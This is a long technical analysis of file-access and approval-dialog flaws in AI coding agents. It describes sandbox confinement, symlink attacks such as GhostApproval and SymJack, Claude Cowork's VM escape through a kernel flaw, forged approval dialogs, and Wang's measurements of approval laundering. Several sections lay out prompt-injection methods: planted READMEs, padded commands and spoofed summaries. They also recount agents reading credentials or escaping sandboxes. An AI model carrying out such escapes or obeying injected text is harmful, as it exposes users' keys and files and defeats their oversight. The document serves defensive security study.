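`openat2` also handles the harder cases. In DuneSlide, Cursor approved a path because it couldn't resolve it, but with `openat2` a failed lookup leaves nothing to write to. In the Claude Code race, a helper program replaced a folder with a link after the check. With `openat2`, the kernel would find that link while opening the file and refuse to follow it out of the workspace. If another process moves directories during the lookup and the kernel can't rule out an escape through "..", the kernel returns an error and the harness can try again. The harness also has to create missing folders through handles, because the helper made its swap while missing folders were being created.

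An older flag, `O_NOFOLLOW`, makes an open fail if the last part of the path is a symbolic link. It catches a link at `notes.txt`, but not one at `config` in `config/app.json`. A stricter flag, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, refuses links anywhere in the path, but *openat2(2)* warns against using it indiscriminately because links are so common that working systems may start to produce errors.

The Go programming language offers this protection in its standard library. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) introduces `os.Root`, a type that holds a directory open, follows links that stay inside it and rejects those that lead outside. Opening a file this way can be much slower than an ordinary open when the path contains many directories. The first version also couldn't rename files, which many programs do every time they save.

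The file functions of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, lack Go's protection against races. Neil explains that Node.js has no functions for opening a file relative to a directory the program already has open. Many MCP servers run on Node.js, so their developers would need extra native code to add this protection.

Even the native version doesn't detect hard links. It also lets a program enter another folder that an administrator has attached inside the workspace. Neil considers this access acceptable because ordinary users can create symbolic links but can't normally attach folders.

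### Putting limits on a process

Safe file-opening code protects only the programs that use it. A shell command opens its own files, so the operating system has to restrict the command's whole process.

Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a process permanently give up file access. The process lists the folders it still needs, and outside them the kernel refuses the file operations that Landlock covers. The limits also apply to every process it starts afterwards, and setting them up doesn't require administrator rights. Landlock's rules refer to real directories, so a link doesn't get around them. But the rules can only grant access, so a harness that makes the workspace writable can't easily make an exception for `.git/hooks` inside it. The process can also keep using files it opened before the limits took effect.

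Bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses on Linux, gives a command and its child processes their own view of the filesystem, in which each folder can be writable, read-only or absent. Bubblewrap can also make a sensitive file inside a writable workspace read-only, but only if the file already exists. Claude Code versions before 2.1.2 left the project's settings file unprotected if it didn't exist at startup, according to Vulners' entry for CVE-2026-25725. When such a file is missing, Claude Code now puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs.

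On macOS, Seatbelt checks each operation against a set of rules as it happens, and it follows links before checking the path. It therefore handles files that appear during a session better than bubblewrap does. Anthropic explains that its sandbox runtime, a separate program that can confine all of Claude Code, builds its list of blocked files on Linux once, at launch. If the agent later clones a second repository into the workspace, that repository's hooks are covered on macOS but not on Linux. Seatbelt's strength still depends on the rules a developer writes, and Pillar's researchers escaped from Antigravity because its rules allowed anything not explicitly forbidden.

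A container gives a group of processes their own filesystem, and usually their own network. The harness, the file tools and the tool servers can all run inside it. But containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a process escape. Containers are also a poor fit for an agent that needs to start its own containers. Docker itself argues that such an agent needs a virtual machine.

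A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) isolates the virtual machine from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor or find something the host has shared with the virtual machine.

None of these mechanisms detects a hard link that already connects the workspace to an outside file. Bubblewrap does make it difficult for a command to create a new one, because Linux doesn't allow hard links between separately mounted folders, even on the same disk. The mechanisms also can't detect that an editor outside the boundary will later run a file that the agent was allowed to write.

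### Which defence stops which failure

The table shows whether each defence stops a harmful write or the code that results from it, provided the boundary is in the right place. In Cursor, the boundary was in the wrong place when the model could choose the working directory.

| Failure | Link-safe opening in the file tools | Sandbox around shell commands only | Whole agent in a sandbox, container or virtual machine |
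|---|---|---|---|
| A file tool follows a link out of the workspace | Yes | No | Yes |
| A path check can't resolve the path and approves it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A program swaps a folder for a link between check and use | Yes | No | Yes |
| A shell command copies a file through a link | No | Yes, if the destination is outside the workspace or on a protected list | Yes, on the same condition |
| A tool server writes to an outside file | Only if the server opens files this way | No | Yes, if the server runs inside |
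| A trusted program runs a configuration file from the workspace | No | Only for files on a protected list | Only for listed files, or if that program also runs inside |
| A hard link in the workspace leads to an outside file | No | No | Only if the agent works on a separate copy |

The shell sandbox looks weak in the first three rows because the harness's file tools usually run outside it, as they did in CVE-2026-39861. Link-safe file tools and a shell sandbox together cover the first four rows, except for copies onto unlisted files inside the workspace.

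Tool servers need their own sandbox or need to run inside the agent's. Sandbox tests by Huang and colleagues suggest that this approach can work. File reads need separate rules because many sandboxes restrict writes much more than reads.

### What Claude Code's sandbox does in practice

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, unlike those in Codex and Cursor. On Windows, it works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. When the sandbox is on, commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. In one optional mode, most sandboxed commands run without approval, even when Claude Code is in Manual mode. A shell command can then change a project file without the approval prompt that the edit tool would have triggered.

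The sandbox also blocks writes to many of the files that other programs act on. Its protected list includes Claude Code's settings, a project's MCP server list, the `.vscode` folder, and Git's hooks and configuration. It also covers files that would make Git treat the working directory itself as a repository. Cohen used a similar trick against Cursor. Users can't exempt any of these files without turning off all of the sandbox's file limits. However, the published list doesn't mention Python environments, and Lisichkin's attack on Cursor replaced a file in one.

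Some routes out of the sandbox are intentional. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user decides whether to allow the retry in Manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a user who allowed a project's test command, expecting it to run in the sandbox, has also allowed it to run with full access.

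If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. One setting disables the retries, and another makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable. Anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should probably turn on both.

By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that shows the risk. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

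Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access could have stopped this, since the request came from the user. With the sandbox on, connecting to the unfamiliar address would normally require approval. Users have to add the credential file to a deny list themselves, and that list applies only to shell commands, so the Read tool needs its own rule.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure comes from a period when users approved most commands themselves, so the reduction would be smaller for people using the newer auto mode. It also measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

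There is even less published information on speed. In May 2026, Anthropic called the overhead minimal and said some file operations were slightly slower, but it gave no measurements. In a comparison of its products, it describes the shell sandbox as quick to start and lists the need for a full startup as a drawback of a virtual machine.

### The Claude Cowork finding

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic chose this design because many office workers can't judge a shell command in an approval dialog. The user connects a folder, and the agent is supposed to reach only that folder and a few files of its own.

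The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes SharedRoot, an attack that researchers at Accomplish AI used in July 2026 to escape this virtual machine on a Mac. They connected a folder and sent the agent one short message. The agent used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to gain administrator rights inside it. Those rights let it reach a shared mount that exposed the whole Mac filesystem. It read and wrote files far outside the connected folder, without a permission prompt. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users had been exposed.

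The shared mount was the underlying cause, although the kernel flaw got most of the attention. Only the kernel inside the virtual machine kept the agent's ordinary account away from the mount, so the kernel flaw was enough to expose it. More generally, a virtual machine can't protect files that the host has shared with it.

SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls the kernel flaw a zero-day, meaning one with no fix available, but also reports that Linux developers fixed it in mid-June. Accomplish AI published its findings on July 23, weeks after the fix. Updating the virtual machine's kernel would close this route, but as long as the whole filesystem stays shared, another flaw of this kind could reopen it.

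The finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's May article on the original design, which said that the virtual machine received the selected folder and Cowork's `.claude` folder, and that nothing else on the host was visible. Either the design had changed or the article described only what was visible to the agent's ordinary account. Willison (2026), who had often complained that sandbox products lack the documentation needed to judge them, had praised the article. It was unusually detailed, but readers could not have predicted the July attack from it.

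Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a direct fix, according to The Next Web. The next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most people. Those who run it locally remain exposed unless they restrict what the virtual machine shares. That seems a weak response to a flaw that gave an agent access to the user's login keys.

### Shared folders in other virtual machines

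Sharing only the project folder is much safer, but a program on the host has to serve that folder to the virtual machine, and that program can have the same path-handling flaws as a harness. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, had several such flaws in 2026.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists the most serious as CVE-2026-77179, with a score of 9.4. On macOS, the host's file server sometimes reopened a deleted file using its old path. A hostile program in the virtual machine could replace one of the parent folders with a link, and the server would follow it to any file the user could reach. In CVE-2026-79994, another host program checked that a path lay in the workspace and then looked it up again to connect, which left time for a swap. Working from a held directory is meant to prevent both kinds of mistake.

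A read-only restriction protects a folder only if it covers every route to that folder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0. The product made a folder read-only at its usual location in the agent's container but left it writable at another location inside the virtual machine. As in Cowork, the host had shared more than the agent was supposed to use.

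Files that an agent changes inside a virtual machine can also be dangerous when the host uses them. In CVE-2026-121614, an agent with write access to a shared repository could change the repository's Git configuration so that Git ran a program of the agent's choice on the host when the user later fetched changes. Docker fixed this in version 0.50.0. Giving the agent a separate clone prevents it from changing the host's Git configuration, but the user still has to review the agent's work before running it.

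### Does strict confinement break ordinary work?

Confining file access to the open folder can block files that a project needs. Many companies keep related projects in one large repository, called a monorepo, and link them together. If a developer opens only `/home/ana/company/web`, which contains a link to `../shared`, a harness that uses `RESOLVE_BENEATH` will refuse to follow the link because it leads outside the open folder.

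Ana can open `/home/ana/company` instead, which keeps the link inside the workspace. But the agent can then change every project in the repository, which may be more than she wants. A harness could also hold a second handle for `shared` and open it only for reading. Either way, Ana decides which folders are available, and a link in a cloned repository can't add another.

Shared package stores are harder to accommodate. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, can keep one copy of each library in a central store and hard-link it into many projects. A strict sandbox stops pnpm from adding libraries to that store. Anthropic recommends granting write access to the specific folder a tool needs, so the tool can still run inside the sandbox.

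That exception is risky for a shared store because a hostile install script could alter libraries that Ana's other projects use. Even without the exception, editing a hard-linked library file in one project can change it in all the projects that share it. A separate store for the agent, with files copied rather than linked, avoids both problems but uses more disk space and requires some repeated downloads.

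Claude Code's sandbox makes a narrow exception for Git worktrees. Git commands run in a worktree need to update the main repository's `.git` folder, which lies outside the worktree, so the sandbox allows those writes. It still blocks changes to the hooks and configuration in that folder.

Anthropic lists Docker and the file-watching program watchman as incompatible with its sandbox. Git can't connect over SSH from inside the sandbox on macOS, and merges can fail when Git has to replace a protected file. Users can exclude a tool such as Docker from the sandbox, but this can undo much of the protection. Docker reads its instructions from files in the project, so an agent could write those files and then have Docker act on them with the user's full access. A virtual machine with its own copy of Docker is safer.

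Anthropic loosened Cowork's confinement for practical reasons. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so any startup failure made Cowork unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent's main process outside the virtual machine, along with local MCP servers, some of which needed access to databases on the user's machine. File reads and writes now also happen on the host, under Cowork's own permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*.

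Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because code still runs in the virtual machine. But Cowork, like Claude Code, now has confined commands and unconfined file tools working in the same folder. The file tools therefore have to handle links correctly, however well the virtual machine confines the commands.

The objection is right that a single strict rule won't suit every project, but most of its examples call for a few carefully chosen exceptions rather than full access for every command. It would help to know how often ordinary commands fail in a sandbox and how often users then let them run outside it, but Anthropic's documentation gives neither figure.

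## Approval dialogs that do not show the real action

When a sandbox or rule stops the agent from acting on its own, the harness often asks the user for approval. The user decides based on what the dialog shows, which can differ from what the machine is about to do.

Claude Code users see fewer approval dialogs now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default. But people who select Manual mode, and users of many other agents, still depend on them.

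### How a harness draws a dialog

Suppose Ana asks her agent to empty `notes.txt`, the forgotten link that leads to her gardening list. The model's tool call contains the name of the edit tool, the path and the new text. A simple harness uses the path twice:

```
ask("Make this edit to " + call.path + "?")    # prints the path as text
if the answer is yes:
    write(call.path, call.new_text)            # follows the path on disk
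```

The first line prints `notes.txt` on the screen. The last line passes the same path to the operating system, which follows the link into the garden project. The dialog repeats the model's request accurately, but Ana can't tell from it which file will change. To show her, the harness has to resolve the path first, then display the canonical path in the dialog.

A real harness also formats the dialog heavily. It may shorten the path, turn the new text into a diff (a comparison of the old and new lines), put a one-line summary above a shell command, and draw everything in a box with a few answers to choose from. Any of these steps can mislead the user. A long command may not fit in the window, and the summary may come from a model acting on injected text.

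File names, commands and MCP server names can come from a stranger's project. If the harness doesn't clean them before displaying them, they may contain formatting that looks like part of the dialog, characters that take up no space, or characters that change the order in which the text appears.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code records several ordinary mistakes of this kind. In one, a shell line moved to an outside folder and then ran a command there, but the approval dialog offered to allow reading from the folder without showing the command. Anthropic fixed this in the release after version 2.1.68, which came out on March 4. In April, version 2.1.113 fixed a bug that kept the session transcript from showing all of a multi-line command if its first line was a comment. Anthropic calls this a "UI-spoofing vector", meaning a way to fake what the user sees.

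A user's answer to a dialog can also do something the user didn't intend. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) describes a bug in the field where users can add a comment to their answer. Pressing Shift+Tab there should have closed the field, but it approved the edit and all further edits in the session. The same release, in August, matched the dialog's wording and "don't ask again" options to the permissions they grant, so presumably they hadn't always matched. In February, Anthropic had fixed dialogs that took over the keyboard while the user was typing. Before the fix, a keystroke meant for a message could have answered a question the user hadn't read.

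### GhostApproval

GhostApproval, which Wiz released on July 8, 2026, is the most thorough published comparison of these dialogs. Wiz tested how six coding agents handled an edit through a symbolic link. Maor Dokhanian, the researcher behind it, said in IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* that he was experimenting with coding assistants when he found he could attack them with a planted link.

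The test repository contained a link named `project_settings.json` and a README with instructions for the agent to add a line to that "settings file". The link pointed to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that can be used to log in to the account remotely, or in some tests to another sensitive file, such as the shell's startup file. The user only had to ask the agent to set up the workspace or follow the README.

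| Product | What the user saw | When the agent wrote to the file | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A question that named only the link | After approval | Report rejected, but newer versions warn about links |
| Cursor | A diff under the link's name | After the user clicked Accept | Fixed in 3.0 |
| Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | After approval | Fixed on May 22 |
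| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button | Before the button appeared | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | No fix announced |
| Augment | No dialog | Without asking | No fix announced |

The flaw in Amazon Q Developer is CVE-2026-12958. Amazon released the fix on May 27 in the language server, a background program the editor plugin relies on. This program normally updates itself, and reloading the editor triggers the update. Users whose network blocks automatic updates have to upgrade the plugin themselves.

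Cursor's flaw is CVE-2026-50549, the failed path resolution that Cato Networks also reported. The official record describes a write without approval, while Wiz describes a user clicking Accept in a dialog that shows a misleading name. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Wiz and Cato tested the flaw in different ways, but the flaw sounds worse in the record than it looks in Wiz's screenshots.

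Wiz reported the problem to Windsurf's maker, Cognition, on March 2 and got an acknowledgment sixteen weeks later. Augment acknowledged Wiz's report within two weeks and promised an update. Neither had released a fix by July 9, when *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the findings. By Wiz's own count, only three of the six vendors fixed the flaw, although Wiz writes that the majority did.

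Wiz also somewhat overstates what an attacker gains from the added key, which it describes as lasting access to the victim's machine without a password. Unlike a changed shell startup file, the key only works if the machine accepts remote logins and the attacker can reach it over the network, which many personal laptops don't allow.

Wiz sells a product that detects writes like these, and it belongs to Google, which makes Antigravity. The vendors' fixes and CVE numbers confirm the flaws in Amazon Q and Cursor. The findings on Windsurf and Augment rely more on Wiz's own screenshots. Wiz doesn't report how many times it ran each test or how often the models refused, so the results show what the products allowed but not how often an attack would succeed.

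### Asking before a write and offering to undo it

Windsurf's Accept and Reject buttons looked like a request for permission, but the agent had already changed the file when they appeared. Clicking Reject only attempted to restore the old contents. Amazon Q labeled its button "Undo", so an attentive user could have worked out that the change had already happened.

This design is convenient for ordinary source code. Ana can run her program with the proposed change before deciding whether to keep it, and she loses little if she rejects it.

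It works badly for files that other programs act on. If the agent adds a login key, the key works while Ana is still reading the diff. If it changes her shell's startup file and she opens a terminal to look into the change, the shell runs the new line. Undoing the edit removes the text but can't reverse what the line has already done. Ana may also leave her desk and not see the buttons for an hour.

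Wiz recommends that agents never write to disk before the user authorizes it. A narrower rule could keep most of the convenience by letting the harness write immediately only when the canonical path is inside the workspace and not on the list of sensitive files, and making it ask first otherwise. This would have stopped the writes to the login keys and the shell's startup file, because both were outside the project.

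Reading a file cannot be undone. In one of the Augment tests, a link named `config.json` pointed to a file of fake cloud credentials outside the workspace. When the user asked about Amazon keys in the project, Augment followed the link without asking and displayed the file's contents in the chat. It also wrongly reported that the key was hardcoded in the project, when it was in the user's home directory. A user who believed this might have searched the project for the problem without realizing that the agent had just read a private file.

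### When the model named the real target

In three of the six products, the model identified the link or its target in its own text before the write. Claude Code's reasoning identified `project_settings.json` as a symbolic link to the Claude settings file, but the dialog then read, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q also identified the link in its reasoning but went ahead with the write. Augment's chat output noted that the file was really a configuration file for zsh, the standard shell on Macs, and Augment then wrote to it without asking.

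(Wiz attributes the same sentence about zsh to both Claude Code and Augment, so one of the two attributions may be a mistake. The conclusion about Claude Code doesn't depend on it, because Wiz also quotes the remark about the settings file.)

This happened because the harness builds the dialog from the tool call field that contains the path. The model writes its reasoning separately, as free text, so a warning there doesn't appear in the dialog unless the developers have provided a way to show it.

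Copying the model's reasoning into the dialog would be a poor fix, because in another session the model might not check where the link leads, or injected text might cause it to describe the file as harmless. The harness can find the link's target by resolving the path through the operating system, which takes a tiny fraction of a second and doesn't depend on the model.

The three cases also show that a model may identify a target as suspicious and still make the edit. In Claude Code, a user who reads the model's reasoning closely might catch the problem, but the dialog is meant to put the important facts in one place so that the user doesn't need to search the reasoning for them.

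Wiz classifies the misleading display as CWE-451, misrepresentation of critical information in a user interface. Anthropic rejected the report within a day as outside its threat model.

### Forged and padded dialogs

In GhostApproval, the dialog left out a fact the harness could have looked up. An attacker can also use injected text to change what the dialog contains. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* calls this "Lies-in-the-Loop" because it makes the human in the loop (HITL) part of the attack. Checkmarx, which sells software security products, demonstrated it on Claude Code in 2025. The agent appeared to have found a security flaw in the user's code and asked for permission to fix it. When the user approved, the attacker's command opened the Calculator app.

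In the simplest version, injected text leads the agent to propose a command with a lot of harmless-looking text after the dangerous part. A terminal shows the end of a long output, so the dangerous part scrolls out of view. A careful user might scroll back up to check, so the attacker can put harmless text at the start as well. The user then has to read the entire command to find the dangerous part.

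Claude Code's dialog also includes a one-line description of the command's purpose. Checkmarx found that injected text could change this description too, so a user who can't follow a long command may rely on a summary the attacker has influenced. Checkmarx doesn't know how Claude Code produces the description, but if the model writes it along with the command, one successful injection can control both.

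Checkmarx suggests generating the summary only after the rest of the dialog is complete, so that it describes the command that will run. That would help, but text hidden in the command could also mislead a second model that reads it. The harness could avoid this by using ordinary code to extract a few facts, such as which programs the command starts and which files it names. These facts would be harder to read than a sentence, and the harness would face the same parsing problems that affect command allowlists.

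The third technique uses formatting. Many chat panels display Markdown, a notation in which certain characters produce headings, links and boxes of code. If the panel interprets Markdown inside a command, the command could close its own box early and display a second box containing a harmless command. Checkmarx found this bug in Copilot Chat in VS Code, but the dialog showed the command correctly until the user had answered. Checkmarx accepts that the bug added no risk to the approval itself, so the attack on a dialog through Markdown remained hypothetical. Checkmarx had also given the agent the text directly instead of hiding it in a document.

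Neither vendor treated the reported behavior as a vulnerability. Anthropic received two reports in late August 2025, one about running commands and one about the forged dialogs, and classified both as informative and outside its threat model. Microsoft closed the report it received on November 4, 2025, without a fix. It replied that the behavior required several unusual steps from the user and didn't reproduce reliably, and that users are expected to review and trust the code they work with. It also passed the report to its engineers to look for ways to make the behavior clearer. Microsoft's decision seems reasonable for the Markdown finding. The padding attack on Claude Code deserved more attention because it worked while the user was deciding whether to approve.

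Anthropic has since added a safeguard against unreadable requests to one part of Claude Code, the list where users can approve recently blocked actions. According to Anthropic, since October 30, 2026, users can't approve a call from this list unless they can read it in full, so they can't approve one that doesn't fit because the terminal window is too short. The same rule would be useful in ordinary approval dialogs, but Anthropic describes it only for this list.

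Limiting the length of commands can interfere with legitimate work, because agents sometimes need to run long ones. Checkmarx recommends splitting long commands into smaller steps, each with its own dialog. It also recommends checking each dialog for suspicious patterns before displaying it, but warns that this will block some legitimate commands and miss some attacks. It says sandboxing may be the best solution, but doubts that a properly sandboxed coding agent can still be useful. That doubt seems outdated now that Codex and Cursor sandbox shell commands by default.

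### When Claude Code started warning about links

Anthropic and Wiz give conflicting accounts of when Claude Code's edit dialog began to warn about symbolic links. Wiz lists version 2.1.42, released on February 13, 2026, and reported the problem the next day. On July 7, just before Wiz published, Anthropic replied that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, after an internal review. If that is right, the version Wiz lists should have displayed a warning, but the prompt Wiz quotes contains only the link's name.

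Anthropic's release notes don't resolve this. The entry for version 2.1.32 doesn't mention a link warning, which seems to count against Anthropic's account. But the notes omit some dialog changes, such as a later one involving shell copies, so the warning could have shipped without an entry.

According to the entry for version 2.1.49, from February 19, dialogs about path safety and the working directory now give the reason for the restriction "instead of a bare prompt with no context". So when Wiz ran its tests, Claude Code could detect a problem with a path and still ask for approval without explaining it. This fits what Wiz saw, although the entry doesn't mention links.

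Both companies could be right. The warning in version 2.1.32 may have covered only some destinations. Or it may have appeared only in the terminal, and Wiz may have tested the VS Code extension, which reportedly still lacked the warning in November. Wiz's description doesn't specify which interface it used.

By July, the edit dialog had improved. Wiz reports that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic had by then also fixed a flaw in the mode that accepts edits automatically, where Claude Code could create new files outside the working directory without showing a dialog if a parent folder was a link. The fix came in the release after version 2.1.68, about three weeks after Wiz's report.

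### Shell copies in version 2.1.129

The warning in the edit dialog didn't help when the agent copied a file with a shell command, which is how the SymJack attack worked. Utevsky compared the dialogs for such copies in two consecutive versions from May 2026:

| Where the link led | Version 2.1.128 | Version 2.1.129 |
|---|---|---|
| The project's list of MCP servers | No warning | A warning about a sensitive file, which named only the link |
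| The project's `.claude` folder | No warning | A warning that Claude was trying to access the folder |
| The user's global Claude configuration | No warning | A warning with the file's full path |
| A private login key outside the project | The path of the link's folder | No main warning; `.ssh/` appeared only in the option to always allow access |

Utevsky writes that the newer version shows the real destination and so prevents the deception SymJack depended on. The table fully supports this only for the global configuration. For the list of MCP servers, one of the two files that SymJack overwrote, the user learned that something sensitive was involved but not which file.

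The last row is the most worrying. The folder's name appeared only in the second answer, so a user who chose the plain "Yes" could have let the agent reach a private key without noticing the name. People about to press Enter on the first option have little reason to read the second.

Anthropic made this change without announcing it. A copy of the version's public release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.129*, lists dozens of changes, some very small, but none about links or the dialogs for shell copies. Users therefore couldn't learn from the notes that the older version had hidden anything or that they had a reason to update.

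Claude Code still did better than its competitors here. Utevsky later added OpenAI's Codex CLI to the SymJack tests, which brought the number of affected companies to six. Besides Claude Code, only GitHub Copilot CLI gave any warning about the link, and its warning was partial. Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and Grok Build gave none.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic extended Claude Code's path checks for `cp` and `mv` to commands that spell out the program's location, such as `/bin/cp`. Until then, the same copy could get different checks depending on how the model wrote the command.

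### The VS Code extension in November 2026

Claude Code's terminal program and its VS Code extension each draw their own approval dialogs, so a fix in one doesn't automatically appear in the other. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news article from mid-November, reported that the dialog in version 2.1.322 of the extension still didn't show where symbolic links led. Its account of the researcher's tests is second-hand, drawn from coverage by the security news sites GBHackers and Cyberpress.

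According to the article, the extension asks for approval when the agent uses a link that leads out of the workspace, but shows only the path relative to the workspace. In the researcher's test, Claude Code asked to write `test.txt` in the folder `helpdocs`. The folder was a link to a location outside the project, but the dialog did not show this. The terminal program resolves the link and shows the destination before it asks for approval.

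For links, the plain terminal gave users better information than the VS Code panel did, which also weakens Checkmarx's suggestion that people choose agents with richer interfaces. Checkmarx reasoned that a VS Code panel can set a dialog apart more clearly than a terminal, where Claude Code's dialog had only a thin border. That may help users notice where the dialog begins and ends.

The researcher described two ways a dangerous link could end up in a project the user has good reason to trust. An attacker who takes over a colleague's account could add one to a shared repository, and everyone else would receive it when they next updated their copy. In some permission modes, the agent can also rename files in the workspace without asking. It could give a link almost the same name as a familiar folder, and the user might not notice the difference in a later dialog.

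Anthropic closed the report as informative. According to the researcher, the company replied that the dialog itself is the safeguard, that the details shown in it aren't part of the security control, and that links fall outside the threat model for permissions. The claim about details is hard to accept, because a user who sees the wrong path has agreed to a different action, and the dialog can't be a safeguard if its details are unreliable. Anthropic's changes to the terminal program suggest that the company considers the destination worth showing. The extension has more than 30 million installations, so the difference affects many people.

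Until the extension changes, users can check the path in the dialog themselves. The researcher recommends using the standard command `realpath` to print the file's canonical path, and refusing the request if that path is outside the workspace. This works, but few people will do it for every edit, and the result can be out of date if another program changes a link after the check. Version 2.1.251 stopped Claude Code's file tools from following a link swapped in after the permission check, according to the August entries in Anthropic's *Changelog*.

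A more practical option is `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, a setting that Anthropic added on October 30. When users turn it on, the tools that write and edit files reject any path outside the working directories, in every permission mode. If the setting resolves links first, as Claude Code's other permission rules do, a misleading dialog can no longer lead to an outside write through these tools. The setting doesn't restrict reads or shell commands, or protect sensitive files inside the project.

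## When the approved action and the executed action differ

Even when an approval dialog shows the correct command, the result can go beyond what the user agreed to. Displaying the real path would have fixed the GhostApproval dialogs, but it doesn't help in such cases.

### A commit that includes too much

Suppose Ana has fixed a bug in `app.py` and staged that file for her next Git commit. She has also changed `scratch.txt`, a file of rough notes that Git already tracks, but hasn't staged those changes because the notes aren't ready for her colleagues. The agent asks to run `git commit -m "wip"`, which commits only the staged changes. The dialog shows this command, and Ana approves it.

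1. The harness starts Git with the approved command.
2. Git runs the project's pre-commit hook. According to Git's manual, `git commit` starts this script automatically unless the user adds an option to skip it.
3. In this project, the hook stages every changed file, so that nobody forgets one.
4. Git makes the commit, which now includes Ana's notes. If the agent later pushes it to a shared server, her colleagues can read them.

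*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives a nearly identical example and describes such hooks as a common convention. Nobody attacked Ana, the dialog was accurate, and the agent ran the command unchanged.

The harness is partly at fault, even though the same thing would have happened if Ana had typed the command herself. Ana is supposed to use the dialog to decide whether to approve the command, and it didn't show that the commit would contain her notes. She may also approve commands in many projects whose hooks she has never read.

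### Two ways to exceed an approval

Wang distinguishes two forms of the problem. In one, the call falls outside the grant, such as when the user allowed one agent to run a script and a different agent runs it. In the other, the call fits the grant, but its effects go beyond what the grant's text covers, as with Ana's commit.

The formal version separates the grant, G, from the call, c, because users often approve a pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm run test`, before a particular command exists. The grant and the call both record a tool, an agent (`agent_id`) and a session (`session_id`). The grant also records the principal (the person who gave the approval) and the scope (the text of the rule), while the call records arguments, such as the exact command to run.

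D_G(c) is true if the call falls within the grant. The symbol σ stands for the state of the machine when the call runs, including any hooks. E(c, σ) is everything the call then does, including through other programs it starts, and Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that the grant's text covers. Wang speaks of approval laundering when the harness runs the call without asking again and at least one of these holds:

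```
not D_G(c)
E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c)
```

For Ana's commit, D_G(c) is true because the call exactly matches the approved command. The second line also holds because E(c, σ) includes committing her notes and Perm_G(c) doesn't. In a project without the hook, σ would be different, and the same call would do only what she approved.

Much depends on which actions an approval covers, and Wang decides this separately for each test. For example, an approved test command may read the project's test files even though the rule doesn't name them, but not the one file that the experiment planted. Wang also limits each grant to the agent and session that received it. The paper acknowledges that these are research choices and that nobody asked users what they thought they were approving.

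*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) reports related failures in agent frameworks, some of which let another user replace an operation after a person had approved it.

### What Wang measured

Wang tested Claude Code 2.1.197 with one model and no hostile text in the task or project. The tests covered six classes of failure, one in two variants, with 19 or 20 valid runs each. Every project contained something that only an excessive action would touch, such as a file containing a marker.

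| Class | What the settings allowed | What counted as exceeding it | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Commands beginning with `npm run test` | The test program read a file that the rule doesn't name | 100% | 84–100% |
| Argument | Exactly `git commit -m "wip"` | A hook added an unstaged change to the commit | 45% | 26–66% |
| Tool, same command name | `cat`, which displays files | The name led to a different program, which changed a file | 100% | 84–100% |
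| Tool, different declared tool | Fetching pages from one website | The agent reached another address with a shell command | 0% | 0–17% |
| Delegation | One script, for the main agent | A subagent ran the script | 95% | 75–99% |
| Temporal | `cat`, in a rule treated as coming from an earlier session | A new session used the rule | 100% | 84–100% |
| Semantic | `cat` and one other tool | The command's description left out the name of the file it touched | 10% | 3–30% |

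The experiment had no dialogs or users. Wang wrote the permission rules into the settings before each run, so the results apply to standing rules. The harness may handle a one-time "yes" differently, although a hook would add Ana's notes in either case.

The agent made a commit in only nine of the 20 runs, and all nine commits included the extra change from the hook. In ten other runs, the agent tried a narrower command, such as one that committed only `app.py`, and Claude Code blocked it because the text didn't match the rule. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit. The 45% for the commit therefore mostly reflects how often the model happened to use the approved wording, rather than how likely the hook is to add the extra change to a commit. The exact rule worked against the user here, since it blocked the narrower commands but allowed one that included too much.

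The 10% figure for descriptions is a rough proxy for whether a person would have understood the command, because Wang's program checked only whether the description mentioned the file's name.

### A familiar name for a different program

The most worrying test used `cat`. When a command gives only a program's name, the shell searches a list of folders, called PATH, and runs the first match. Wang put a different program named `cat` in a folder that the shell would search before the usual one. When the agent asked to display a file, the substitute program also changed a configuration file in all 20 runs.

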